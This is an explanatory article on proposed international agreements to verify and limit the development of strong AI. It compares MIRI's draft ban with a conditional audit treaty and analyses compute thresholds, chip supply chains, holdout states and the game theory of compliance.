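# International reporting and oversight to control the spread of strong AI

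## What would an oversight regime ask of states?

Under international oversight of strong AI, every state able to host the development of very capable AI would report that work to other states and let outsiders inspect it. Strong AI matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual work. The term covers what researchers usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI) and anything beyond it, up to superintelligence, which is substantially better than humans at all intellectual tasks. (The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" differently, to mean a machine that has a mind.) Supporters of oversight fear that people could lose control of such systems, or that a government or an armed group could use them to do enormous harm, and they doubt that any country can prevent this by regulating only its own companies. No treaty of this kind exists, so the best guides to what one would require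 are the drafts that researchers have published, especially two from 2025.

Most of the vocabulary comes from older weapons treaties. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to states or groups that did not have it. An oversight regime consists of the rules, declarations, inspections and institutions that states use to check one another's AI work. A declaration is a state's formal report of its relevant sites, equipment and activities, and verification is how the other parties judge whether that report is true and complete. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP.

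Governments have used treaties for two purposes, and the proposals for AI mix them. Nonproliferation keeps a capability from spreading. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, the states with nuclear weapons promised not to transfer them and the other members promised not to acquire them. Arms control limits rivals that already have the capability. In the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to deploy no more than 6,000 nuclear warheads. With AI, the same rule can serve either purpose, depending on who signs it. A cap on the size of training runs would be arms control for the United States and China, which would each give up part of their lead in return for assurance that the other was also complying. For a country with a few data centres and no leading developer, the same cap would be nonproliferation, because the country would be promising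 not to acquire a capability that others already have.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) combine both purposes in one text. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. They note that the NPT was written to limit the spread of a weapon some states already had, whereas nobody has superintelligence yet. Their draft therefore has every member renounce it, including the two leaders.

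### Early proposals

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) collects proposals for controlling strong AI that were made long before it looked close, many of them short on detail. Bill Hibbard called for international regulation to ensure that AGI would value the long-term well-being of humans, but gave little detail on how. James Hughes wanted governments to treat AGI like earlier technologies, with a national agency in charge in each state and global cooperation between them. Richard Posner, an American judge, suggested a law, covering only the United States, under which a federal board would review research projects in dangerous fields and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival.

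Sotala and Yampolskiy considered Wilson's proposal possibly the most detailed of its time. Wilson wanted a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about AGI or some other dangerous line of research. If they decided there was, member states would have to regulate the research or even temporarily prohibit it. He also proposed ethical oversight bodies for researchers, monitoring for abuses of dangerous technologies, and oversight of scientific publications.

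The legal scholar John McGinnis opposed regulating the development of AGI and thought that government should instead fund research into making it safe. He and several other writers argued that a country could develop AGI unnoticed far more easily than nuclear weapons, and that limits in one country might give others a reason to speed up. Carl Shulman, who treated the matter as a problem of arms control, was more hopeful. He suggested that early AI systems could search the results of mass surveillance for signs of forbidden projects, and that a machine inspector could have unlimited access to a state's secrets but be able to report only treaty violations. He also thought that the prospect of such a destabilising technology might push leaders to cooperate more than they usually do. The machine inspector is the weakest of these ideas, because it requires an AI that both sides trust, and whether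 AI can be trusted is close to what is in dispute.

Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that many nations would have to agree that they need rules, and that each government would have to enforce those rules effectively at home. Both are necessary because a single country that stays out might cause the catastrophe, however strict the rest are, and an agreement achieves little if a country's own developers evade it. Both writers warned that developers who privately think the fears overblown may follow only the letter of the rules, so somebody has to persuade them as well as their governments. Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation in general because an arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes, but they could not say which form would work best.

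Ben Goertzel and his co-author Pitt suggested that governments might not act before an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that makes the possibility of AGI as plain to the public and policymakers as the Soviet satellite made the possibility of spaceflight in 1957. But full human-level AGI might follow quite soon afterward, while a new arms control treaty would take considerably longer to negotiate. Scher and colleagues at MIRI note that START came after nine years of intermittent talks. Some forecasters they cite put the median date for the automation of AI research, after which progress could become very fast, between 2028 and 2033. Talks that opened in 2026 and ran at START's pace would end in 2035, though frightened governments may move faster. Having a treaty text ready before the shock arrives could shorten the delay, and Scher and colleagues give this as a reason for writing theirs.

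Goertzel and Pitt's second objection did more to shape what came later. They argued that there is no clear division between narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, and AGI, and that attempts to define one had failed. A treaty needs a dividing line that both sides can identify. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) proposed an international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The agency would uphold global "red lines" against, for instance, weaponised or uncontainable AI. But inspectors need something to measure, and whether a system is uncontainable is still a matter of opinion.

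Most recent drafts would ask states to measure compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals that had appeared since 2023 and found that most set a training threshold, an amount of compute above which special rules apply. Compute is a useful measure because more of it tends to produce a more capable model, and because it comes from chips, which have few makers and which authorities can find and count. As long as leading developers need thousands of expensive chips, the old claim that AGI would need little infrastructure is also weaker. But compute is a rough proxy. The lowest thresholds in the reviewed proposals range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference, which suggests that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model.

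### The MIRI draft: a ban with inspectors

The MIRI draft forbids its members to develop superintelligence or to permit its development on their territory. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can safely test for that ability, the draft presumes that any AI development that breaks its limits without authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence, without requiring proof of the developer's intent.

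The agreement forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state must report each run before it starts and obtain approval. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are unrestricted. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. Anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of those models. Governments cannot recall them, but can still stop people from improving them on a large scale. The coalition's technical staff could grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

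These numbers are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and would have broken the ban. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above that threshold as of mid-2025. They chose the threshold partly as a buffer, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have.

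Approval for the middle band would be intrusive. The state would hand over all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and give supervised access to all the training data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present at the facility and agree in writing before training starts, and either country's inspectors could refuse. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. Once training starts, the technical staff could ask for copies of the model at any stage and order a pause if its behaviour worries them. An American laboratory would therefore need Chinese permission for a run well below the size of a leading model, and a laboratory in France or India would need permission from both countries.

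The second set of duties concerns chips. The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Any cluster with a capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, must be registered. Chips in separate machines count as one cluster if they stand in the same place, share a fast enough connection or work on the same task. The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s, at half their maximum speed in a low-precision number format, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. An unregistered cluster of that size could therefore pass 10^22 FLOP, where the monitored band begins, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach 10^24, where training is forbidden.

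Each state has 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find all the AI chip clusters the agreement covers within its borders, move them into declared facilities and file a register of them. The register lists the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and interconnections, and the state must update it at least every 90 days. The state must also announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. A broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction. Owners keep their property, and large data centres can stay where they are, but inspectors monitor how the chips run, and the operator must switch them off if monitoring cannot give enough assurance. Military and intelligence data centres are not exempt, but they are subject to less intrusive methods. The same monitoring extends up the supply chain to the factories, and a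 plant that cannot be monitored must stop making AI chips.

Readers used to arms control will probably find the limits on research the strangest part of the draft. Scher and colleagues say such limits are normally a bad idea, but argue that a cap on compute fails without them. They cite an estimate that the compute required for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, then after a little more than four years a training run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no permission, could produce what takes 10^24 FLOP today. A single discovery can lower the requirement faster. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it about sevenfold. So the draft restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose systems, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. It does not restrict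 research on specific applications.

To enforce this, each state would create or empower an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes those who do banned work. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The authors think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world have the relevant skills. A state would therefore be subjecting named individuals, as well as its machines, to oversight.

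An executive council governs all this, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It decides by consensus, and either country can veto the technical staff's decisions. Members may request a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, called a challenge inspection, which the council must approve. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that a state would have five days to answer an inquiry about its conduct. A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and cooperate while the others made sure that it did not keep the means to pursue superintelligence.

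*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same numerical limits on training and chip clusters but gives authority to a new international agency instead of a two-power council. The agency's council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states, and a majority can approve a challenge inspection. The agency's own staff, rather than officials of two rival powers, review training runs, and a run may go ahead if they do not respond within 30 days. Most countries would surely find this easier to accept, but it would let other states outvote Washington and Beijing on inspections of American and Chinese sites. The MIRI paper argues that power over the agreement has to reflect who leads in AI.

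### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty: development under audit

Scholefield and colleagues used their review to develop a milder proposal, a "conditional AI safety treaty". It also has a compute threshold, but crossing it triggers scrutiny, not an automatic ban. They don't give a figure for the threshold and would leave AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models, to set it, revise it and decide how to calculate it.

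An institute or another public body would test each model above the threshold during development, at intervals the institutes approve. The testers would have more access than an ordinary user and could examine some or all of the model's inner workings. They would have to be satisfied that the model posed no unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, other malfunction or malicious use. If they found such a risk, the state would have to make sure development paused. Other auditors, possibly accredited private firms, would check the developer's information security and how well its management handles risk. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much compute each one uses. States would report sales and purchases of AI hardware and accept on-site inspections, including challenge inspections.

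The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it could not work without the United States and China. Several other proposals reserve the most dangerous work for a single international laboratory, which they exempt from the general limits, but this treaty has no such exemption.

| | MIRI draft | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|
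| **What a state declares** | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents; every transfer of AI chips; every training run above 10^22 FLOP, with its code and data | Sales and purchases of AI hardware; cloud customers and their compute use; in effect, every model above a threshold still to be set |
| **What it opens** | Data centres, chip factories, training data and copies of models; researchers, for interviews | The inner workings of models above the threshold; developers' security and management; sites, for inspection |
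| **What it gives up** | Training above 10^24 FLOP; research that makes general-purpose AI or AI chips more efficient; free trade in chips and the machines that make them | The right to continue with a model that the testers judge too dangerous |
| **Who decides** | The United States and China, each with a veto | AI safety institutes, with each state responsible for enforcement |

The choice between a halt and a conditional treaty depends largely on whether tests can reveal danger in time. The MIRI proposal argues that they can't, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as its creation, which is harder, so the proposal puts the halt first. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge, quoting the UK's institute, that present evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They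 also report Luca Righetti's argument that signs of danger are ambiguous too, since a model that answers biology questions well cannot necessarily help a novice make a weapon. Given these limits, a strict institute might pause nearly every model above the threshold, making the conditional treaty close to a ban, while a lenient one might approve a model on weak evidence.

Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so members would have to accept one another's results. China, for example, would have to rely on American tests of American models, and vice versa. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by placing the rival's inspectors on site, but that would expose far more secret information.

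The conditional treaty would require smaller sacrifices. Developers could keep building more capable models, with whatever benefits those bring, and some of the machinery already exists. The British and American institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. MIRI's draft agreement acknowledges that its own terms would mean forgoing useful AI, end the United States' lead, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. It also acknowledges that the political will for it does not exist. The draft justifies these drawbacks on the grounds that the alternative carries a serious chance of extinction, and it offers little other justification for readers who think that chance is very low.

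The MIRI register would also reach more states than a threshold for large training runs, which would mainly affect the few countries whose companies can afford such runs. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents is, by MIRI's comparison, about what a well-funded university laboratory has, so the register would include states that have no leading AI developer and may never have thought they could host strong AI.

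## Does every capable state have to take part?

A register like MIRI's could cover dozens of states, and any of them might refuse to join. Many supporters of oversight believe that a single refusal could defeat the arrangement. They reason that one uncontrolled superintelligence, built anywhere, would be enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe, and that a holdout (a state that could host strong AI work but stays outside the regime) could build one before anyone could stop it. If so, an agreement that includes all capable states but one would only delay the catastrophe. Scher and colleagues accept most of this argument and say that a halt must extend to all countries, but they do not accept that a holdout is unstoppable, and their draft depends on stopping it.

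The risk that at least one state won't comply grows with the number of states. Suppose that n states could host the work and that each complies with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is 0.95^n, which is 0.60 for ten states and 0.21 for thirty. For thirty states to have a 0.95 chance of all complying, each would have to comply with probability 0.998. The risk also grows with time. If each state has a 0.95 chance of complying for one decade, ten states have only a 0.21 chance of all complying for three decades, and MIRI researchers think a halt might have to last that long.

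States don't decide independently. They see the same evidence about the danger and face pressure from the same great powers, so whatever leads one state to comply will tend to lead others to comply too. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and argues that any leader who understood that superintelligence would kill everyone would want a treaty, out of fear for their own life. Suppose each state complies with probability 0.95. If their decisions are perfectly correlated, the chance that thirty states all comply is also 0.95. If we don't know how their decisions are related, the chance that all comply is between 0.5 and 0.95 for ten states, and between 0 and 0.95 for thirty. The low values require that states hardly ever violate the treaty at the same time, which is hard to imagine. But correlation also means that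 many governments might leave at once if they came to think the danger was exaggerated.

A state that breaks the rules may also fail to build superintelligence. In the example of thirty independent states, suppose that a violator has a one in five chance of being able to build it and, if able, a one in five chance of finishing before the others stop it. With these invented numbers, the chance that at least one state breaks the rules is still 79%, but the chance that at least one builds superintelligence is about 6%. A regime can therefore survive imperfect compliance if holdouts lack the means or if others can stop them.

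### Would one unsafe system be enough?

Whether every capable state has to take part depends on the danger. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the worst uses of AI that remains a tool, such as engineered pandemics or police-state surveillance. They insist on universal participation because AI that escapes human control could take power from everyone, wherever it was built. A state outside the agreement could cause this while only trying to get rich, whereas a nuclear weapon does no harm until somebody decides to use it. If the danger is mass unemployment, one small state staying out would hardly matter.

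Even the claim about loss of control is a matter of probability. Many of the experts cited by Scher and colleagues at MIRI put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. If they are right, a superintelligence built by a state that stayed out would probably not cause extinction. Scher and colleagues reply that no government tolerates a 10% risk of anything comparable.

The danger from a holdout also depends on what AI systems the other states have. If the leading states had well-tested systems far stronger than the holdout's, they might contain the damage. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, may take far fewer resources than any defence, and because defences that would eventually work may arrive too late. Under the total ban they propose, though, the other states would have no such systems, which makes it the arrangement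 most exposed to a single holdout. The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would leave its members better equipped against a holdout, but it would also let them build more dangerous systems themselves.

### Who has the computing power?

Very few countries have much AI computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that by October 2026 the United States had received 72% of the computing capacity added since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. The rest of the world had received roughly 18%. The US share has been rising. *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures, puts the US share of new capacity at 60 to 63% in 2022–2024, 72% in 2025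 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Britain, Germany and Japan used to be supercomputing powers but now play only marginal roles, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies held just over 5%, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

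However, the countries that host data centres are not always the ones where developers are based. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reports that sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, added capacity equal to about 700,000 H100s between January and October 2026, probably for Chinese tenants. ChinaTalk estimates that rented foreign chips supply about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. These figures are uncertain, since in April ChinaTalk put the overall share above a third. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, the former White House official Chris McGuire ranks Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia third, fourth, fifth and eighth in the world for AI chip imports relative to the size of their economies. He attributes much of this to smuggling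 into China.

It is unclear whether Malaysia counts as a state that could host strong AI. It has the buildings, power and chips, but foreign companies own or rent much of the equipment. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish activity on a country's territory from activity by companies headquartered there, and point out that neither alone gives the government control. Vietnam, for instance, has chip assembly plants but few companies of its own in the supply chain, while Switzerland has the reverse. In early November 2026 Oracle, an American company, cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to China's Tencent after American officials expressed concern. An oversight regime would probably benefit from having the host country sign as well as the owner's country, since inspectors need permission to enter and the host could seize the machines.

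### How much would a holdout need?

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. At 40% utilisation it does 4 × 10^14, so a thousand of them do 4 × 10^17. They would reach 10^24 FLOP, the size at which MIRI would forbid training, in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At the price MIRI gives, those chips would cost around $31 million. Sixteen H100s, the most that an unregistered cluster could contain, would need about five years. (MIRI's two-year figure rests on more generous assumptions about speed.)

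Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock of AI compute at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s in May 2026. Dozens of governments could afford a thousand H100s, which is one 20,000th of that stock.

Training a frontier model takes far more compute. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The thousand H100s would need 40 years to complete that run, and a developer would need roughly 145,000 to finish it in 100 days. Only a few countries, possibly including Malaysia, have that many chips in one place. So the number of states that must take part could be very small or very large, depending on how much compute a dangerous system requires.

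### How far behind are the followers?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in "a couple of years". They base both estimates on how existing models compare in tests.

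Other measurements of China's lag give similar results. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States leads by about 6.5 months. The institute calculated that having roughly 16 times as much training compute should give the United States a 13-month lead, and that Chinese developers recover about half of it through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026. That ranking may understate the gap, since American and British government testers found Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities.

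Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model soon after launching it in July 2026. Several of China's best models have open weights, so open-weight models are probably not much further behind the leaders than Chinese models are. Any state that doesn't take part can therefore download a model less than a year or so behind the leaders and use its own compute to improve it.

The MIRI figures of six months and two years are estimates of how long followers would take to reach the point where the leaders had stopped. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much further superintelligence lies beyond that. A halt would also change how fast followers move. At present they copy from the leaders' outputs and published weights, and many of them use chips that American companies designed. If the United States and China both stopped, a third country could still reach the point where they stopped,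 but it would then have nothing better to copy and would have to make every further advance itself. Two years therefore looks pessimistic as an estimate of how long a two-power pact could protect the world. But researchers who lost their jobs because of the pact might move to the third country and speed up its progress.

### How better algorithms erode a threshold

The threefold yearly gain in efficiency that MIRI cites would quickly weaken a fixed threshold. If algorithmic progress makes training g times more efficient each year, after t years a run at threshold T achieves what a run of T × g^t would have achieved when the treaty began. With threefold gains, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years into the treaty would match an initial run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. With sixfold gains, it would match an initial run of 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly half the size of Grok 4's training run.

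Published estimates vary considerably. MIRI takes its threefold figure from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval was five to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold, so the sixfold figure is slightly above their range. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Those figures measure the cost of using models rather than training them, and partly reflect cheaper hardware, so they can't be used directly in the formula for training.

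| Yearly gain | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.8 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| 6-fold | 6 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^27 |

The limit on unregistered chips weakens in the same way. After three years of threefold annual gains, a single H100 would be more useful for training than 16 were at the start. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them might be impossible and would certainly be wrong. Governments could lower the thresholds every year, but each cut would bring more people and countries under inspection.

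There is reason to think a halt would slow algorithmic progress. The historical rate came from a large, growing industry that ran huge numbers of experiments and published many of the results. A lone holdout with a few thousand chips could hardly match it, especially if limits on research kept everyone else from supplying improvements. But Scher and colleagues fear that AI able to do AI research would find more efficient algorithms fast enough to make up for limits on hardware, which is one reason they want the halt to begin before such systems exist.

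### Could others stop a holdout?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* imagines that the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain are all convinced their survival depends on nobody building superintelligence, and say clearly that they would act in self-defence. Even a leader who thought they were mistaken would probably not want to defy them. The companion page accepts that deterrence might fail and that these countries might then have to use military force. It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

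This is a good reply if the holdout is a small or middling state. It is much weaker if the holdout is the United States or China, because no coalition could coerce either of them without risking a war between nuclear powers. Those two have to agree voluntarily. With any other state, the coalition has to discover the project, agree on what it has found and act before the work is finished. Scher and colleagues' draft lets AI chips continue to exist so that people can keep using the AI they already have, and they acknowledge that this makes enforcement harder. A state that already had a large data centre could attempt a breakout quickly, whereas if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild.

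### Would a few suppliers be enough?

Some people are more hopeful because the industry is so concentrated. If only a handful of countries can make advanced chips, an agreement among those countries and the leading developers could leave every holdout without the means to build strong AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that almost all AI compute flows through a single chip foundry in Taiwan. That foundry, TSMC, also does the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* explains. Most of that memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese and American companies make much of the other equipment.

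That is a list of six governments: the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Taiwan would need some special arrangement, since most states do not recognise it as a state. If each government complied independently with probability 0.95, all six would comply with probability 0.74, compared with 0.21 for thirty. Scher and colleagues come fairly close to this view. They want every country in the agreement, but they believe a determined coalition led by the United States and China could bring in the other potential developers or hold them back.

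The suppliers may be able to keep control until at least 2030. China has tried hardest to do without them, and it is still far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. It expects Nvidia's lead in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold between those years, but its lead in compute per unit of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Huawei's first AI chip with a new stacked design intended to make up for this is not due until 2030. If China cannot become independent before then, Brazil and Saudi Arabia almost certainly can't. But the suppliers would have to limit their sales to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that sales of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing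 power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Chips that suppliers have already sold are a bigger weakness. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so a supplier's records do not reliably show where its chips are. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, and each year without an agreement leaves more chips in more places.

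Suppose a holdout ran 10,000 H100s, one in 2,000 of the May 2026 stock, for a year. At 40% utilisation they would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose also that superintelligence needed a hundred times as much compute as Grok 4, or 5 × 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the holdout's year-long run would be large enough after about five and a half years. If they cut it by a factor of six, that would take a little over three years. The hundredfold figure is a guess, and the holdout's algorithms would probably not improve that fast while everyone else had stopped. But if the leading states stopped selling chips and went on publishing better algorithms, the holdout could use those algorithms, and control of the chip supply might protect the leading states for only a few years.

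## Why would a state refuse to join, or join and cheat?

If controls on the chip supply can last only a few years, oversight will eventually depend on governments choosing not to build strong AI even though they could. Some governments have reasons not to join an agreement. Others might gain more by joining and continuing development in secret, because their rivals would then be holding back.

### Reasons to stay out

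The most obvious reason is the potential gain from developing strong AI first. A Lawfare essay says that both sides in the race between the United States and China believe the winner will "rule the world". It adds that coming second could mean annihilation if a war followed. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites estimates that AI could be worth between $17.1 trillion and $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, and the first developer might get an outsized share by setting standards and entering new markets early.

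AGI may bring a smaller military advantage than the states racing to build it expect. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not allow a state to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power in a first strike. Nobody could test such a strike beforehand, and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about the technology. A government that expects AGI to bring supremacy will be reluctant to give up that prospect, even if Fearon is right.

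Fear of a rival can push a government to race even when it regards the technology as dangerous. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain military dominance, which the United States considers equally bad. A government that cares only about national survival would go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. If inspections could reduce the risk from China to below 10%, the same government would hold back.

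Governments may also disagree about how dangerous strong AI is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction or a permanent loss of control. Two governments with equally good advisers could easily reach different conclusions, and the less worried one would see oversight as a heavy burden with little benefit.

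Some companies would lose a lot of money under a treaty and would lobby against it. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, blames the technology industry's political power for weakening American export controls on China, though he gives little evidence. Elections can make governments easier to persuade. Roussel and colleagues note that an American party facing a presidential election every four years may favour short-term policies over the country's long-term interest.

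However, the industry is divided. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the American government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. A leading developer may well want a limit that also binds its competitors, but asking for tools requires much less of it than accepting a cap.

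Late developers also object that a freeze would preserve the leaders' advantage. Under MIRI's limits, for instance, China could keep DeepSeek-V3, although it exceeds the size allowed for new models. India could download the weights but not train an equivalent of its own. *The IAEA Solution* models a possible remedy, in which the laggard gives up a particular technology and the leader shares some of its other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, presumably because a laggard that broke it would lose the discoveries.

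### When does cheating pay?

Suppose a state has joined and is considering a secret project. Let B be what it gains if nobody finds out, L what it loses if somebody does, and p the probability of detection. If complying is worth 0, cheating is worth, on average:

(1 − p)B − pL

The state complies when this is zero or less, which means when:

p ≥ B/(B + L)

If the gain B equals the loss L, the probability of detection must be at least 0.5. If the gain is nine times the loss, it must be at least 0.9, and if the loss is nine times the gain, 0.1 is enough. These values and all the payoffs and risks below, including those in the published models, are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones.

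A cheating state risks detection at any time before its project succeeds, and the total chance of that can be much higher than the chance in a single inspection. If each inspection independently had a 20% chance of finding the project, the chance of finding it would be 59% over four inspections and 91% over eleven.

The formula also assumes that a state loses its whole gain when others catch it. With AI that may be false, since a state could hide a copy of the weights. If it keeps a fraction k of the gain, the condition becomes:

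p ≥ B/((1 − k)B + L)

If the penalty equals the gain from cheating (B = L) and a caught state keeps half the gain (k = 0.5), the probability of detection must be at least 0.67 to deter cheating. If a caught state keeps the whole gain and the penalty is smaller than the gain, the required probability exceeds 1, so no amount of inspection would deter it. Other states would have to threaten a bigger penalty or find a way to take back the gain.

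### How beliefs about the danger change the game

How much a state gains from cheating depends on how dangerous it thinks the project is. Suppose that success would be worth 100, a catastrophe would cost 1,000, and the government believes the probability of catastrophe is r. If everyone else is holding back, racing is worth:

100(1 − r) − 1,000r = 100 − 1,100r

A secret project has positive value to the government only when the perceived risk, r, is below 1/11, or about 9%. At a perceived risk of 5%, the project is worth 45. If the penalty for being caught is 100, inspectors would need a 31% chance of finding the project to deter the government. At 10%, the project is worth −10, so the government would not want it even without inspections.

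The same 9% threshold separates two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

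The table shows how beliefs determine which game two states are playing. It gives one state's payoffs, assuming that losing to a rival lowers its payoff by 100, that two racers are equally likely to win, and that the risk of catastrophe is the same whether one state races or both do.

| What the two states do | Payoff if r = 5% | Payoff if r = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| This state races alone | 45 | −65 |
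| Both race | −50 | −150 |
| The rival races alone | −145 | −235 |

If both states see a 5% risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (a payoff of 45 rather than 0) or races (−50 rather than −145), so both race and each gets −50. At 15% it is a stag hunt, in which each state does best by matching its rival. A state should then hold back if it is at least 57% confident that its rival will. If both saw a 30% risk, 23% confidence would be enough.

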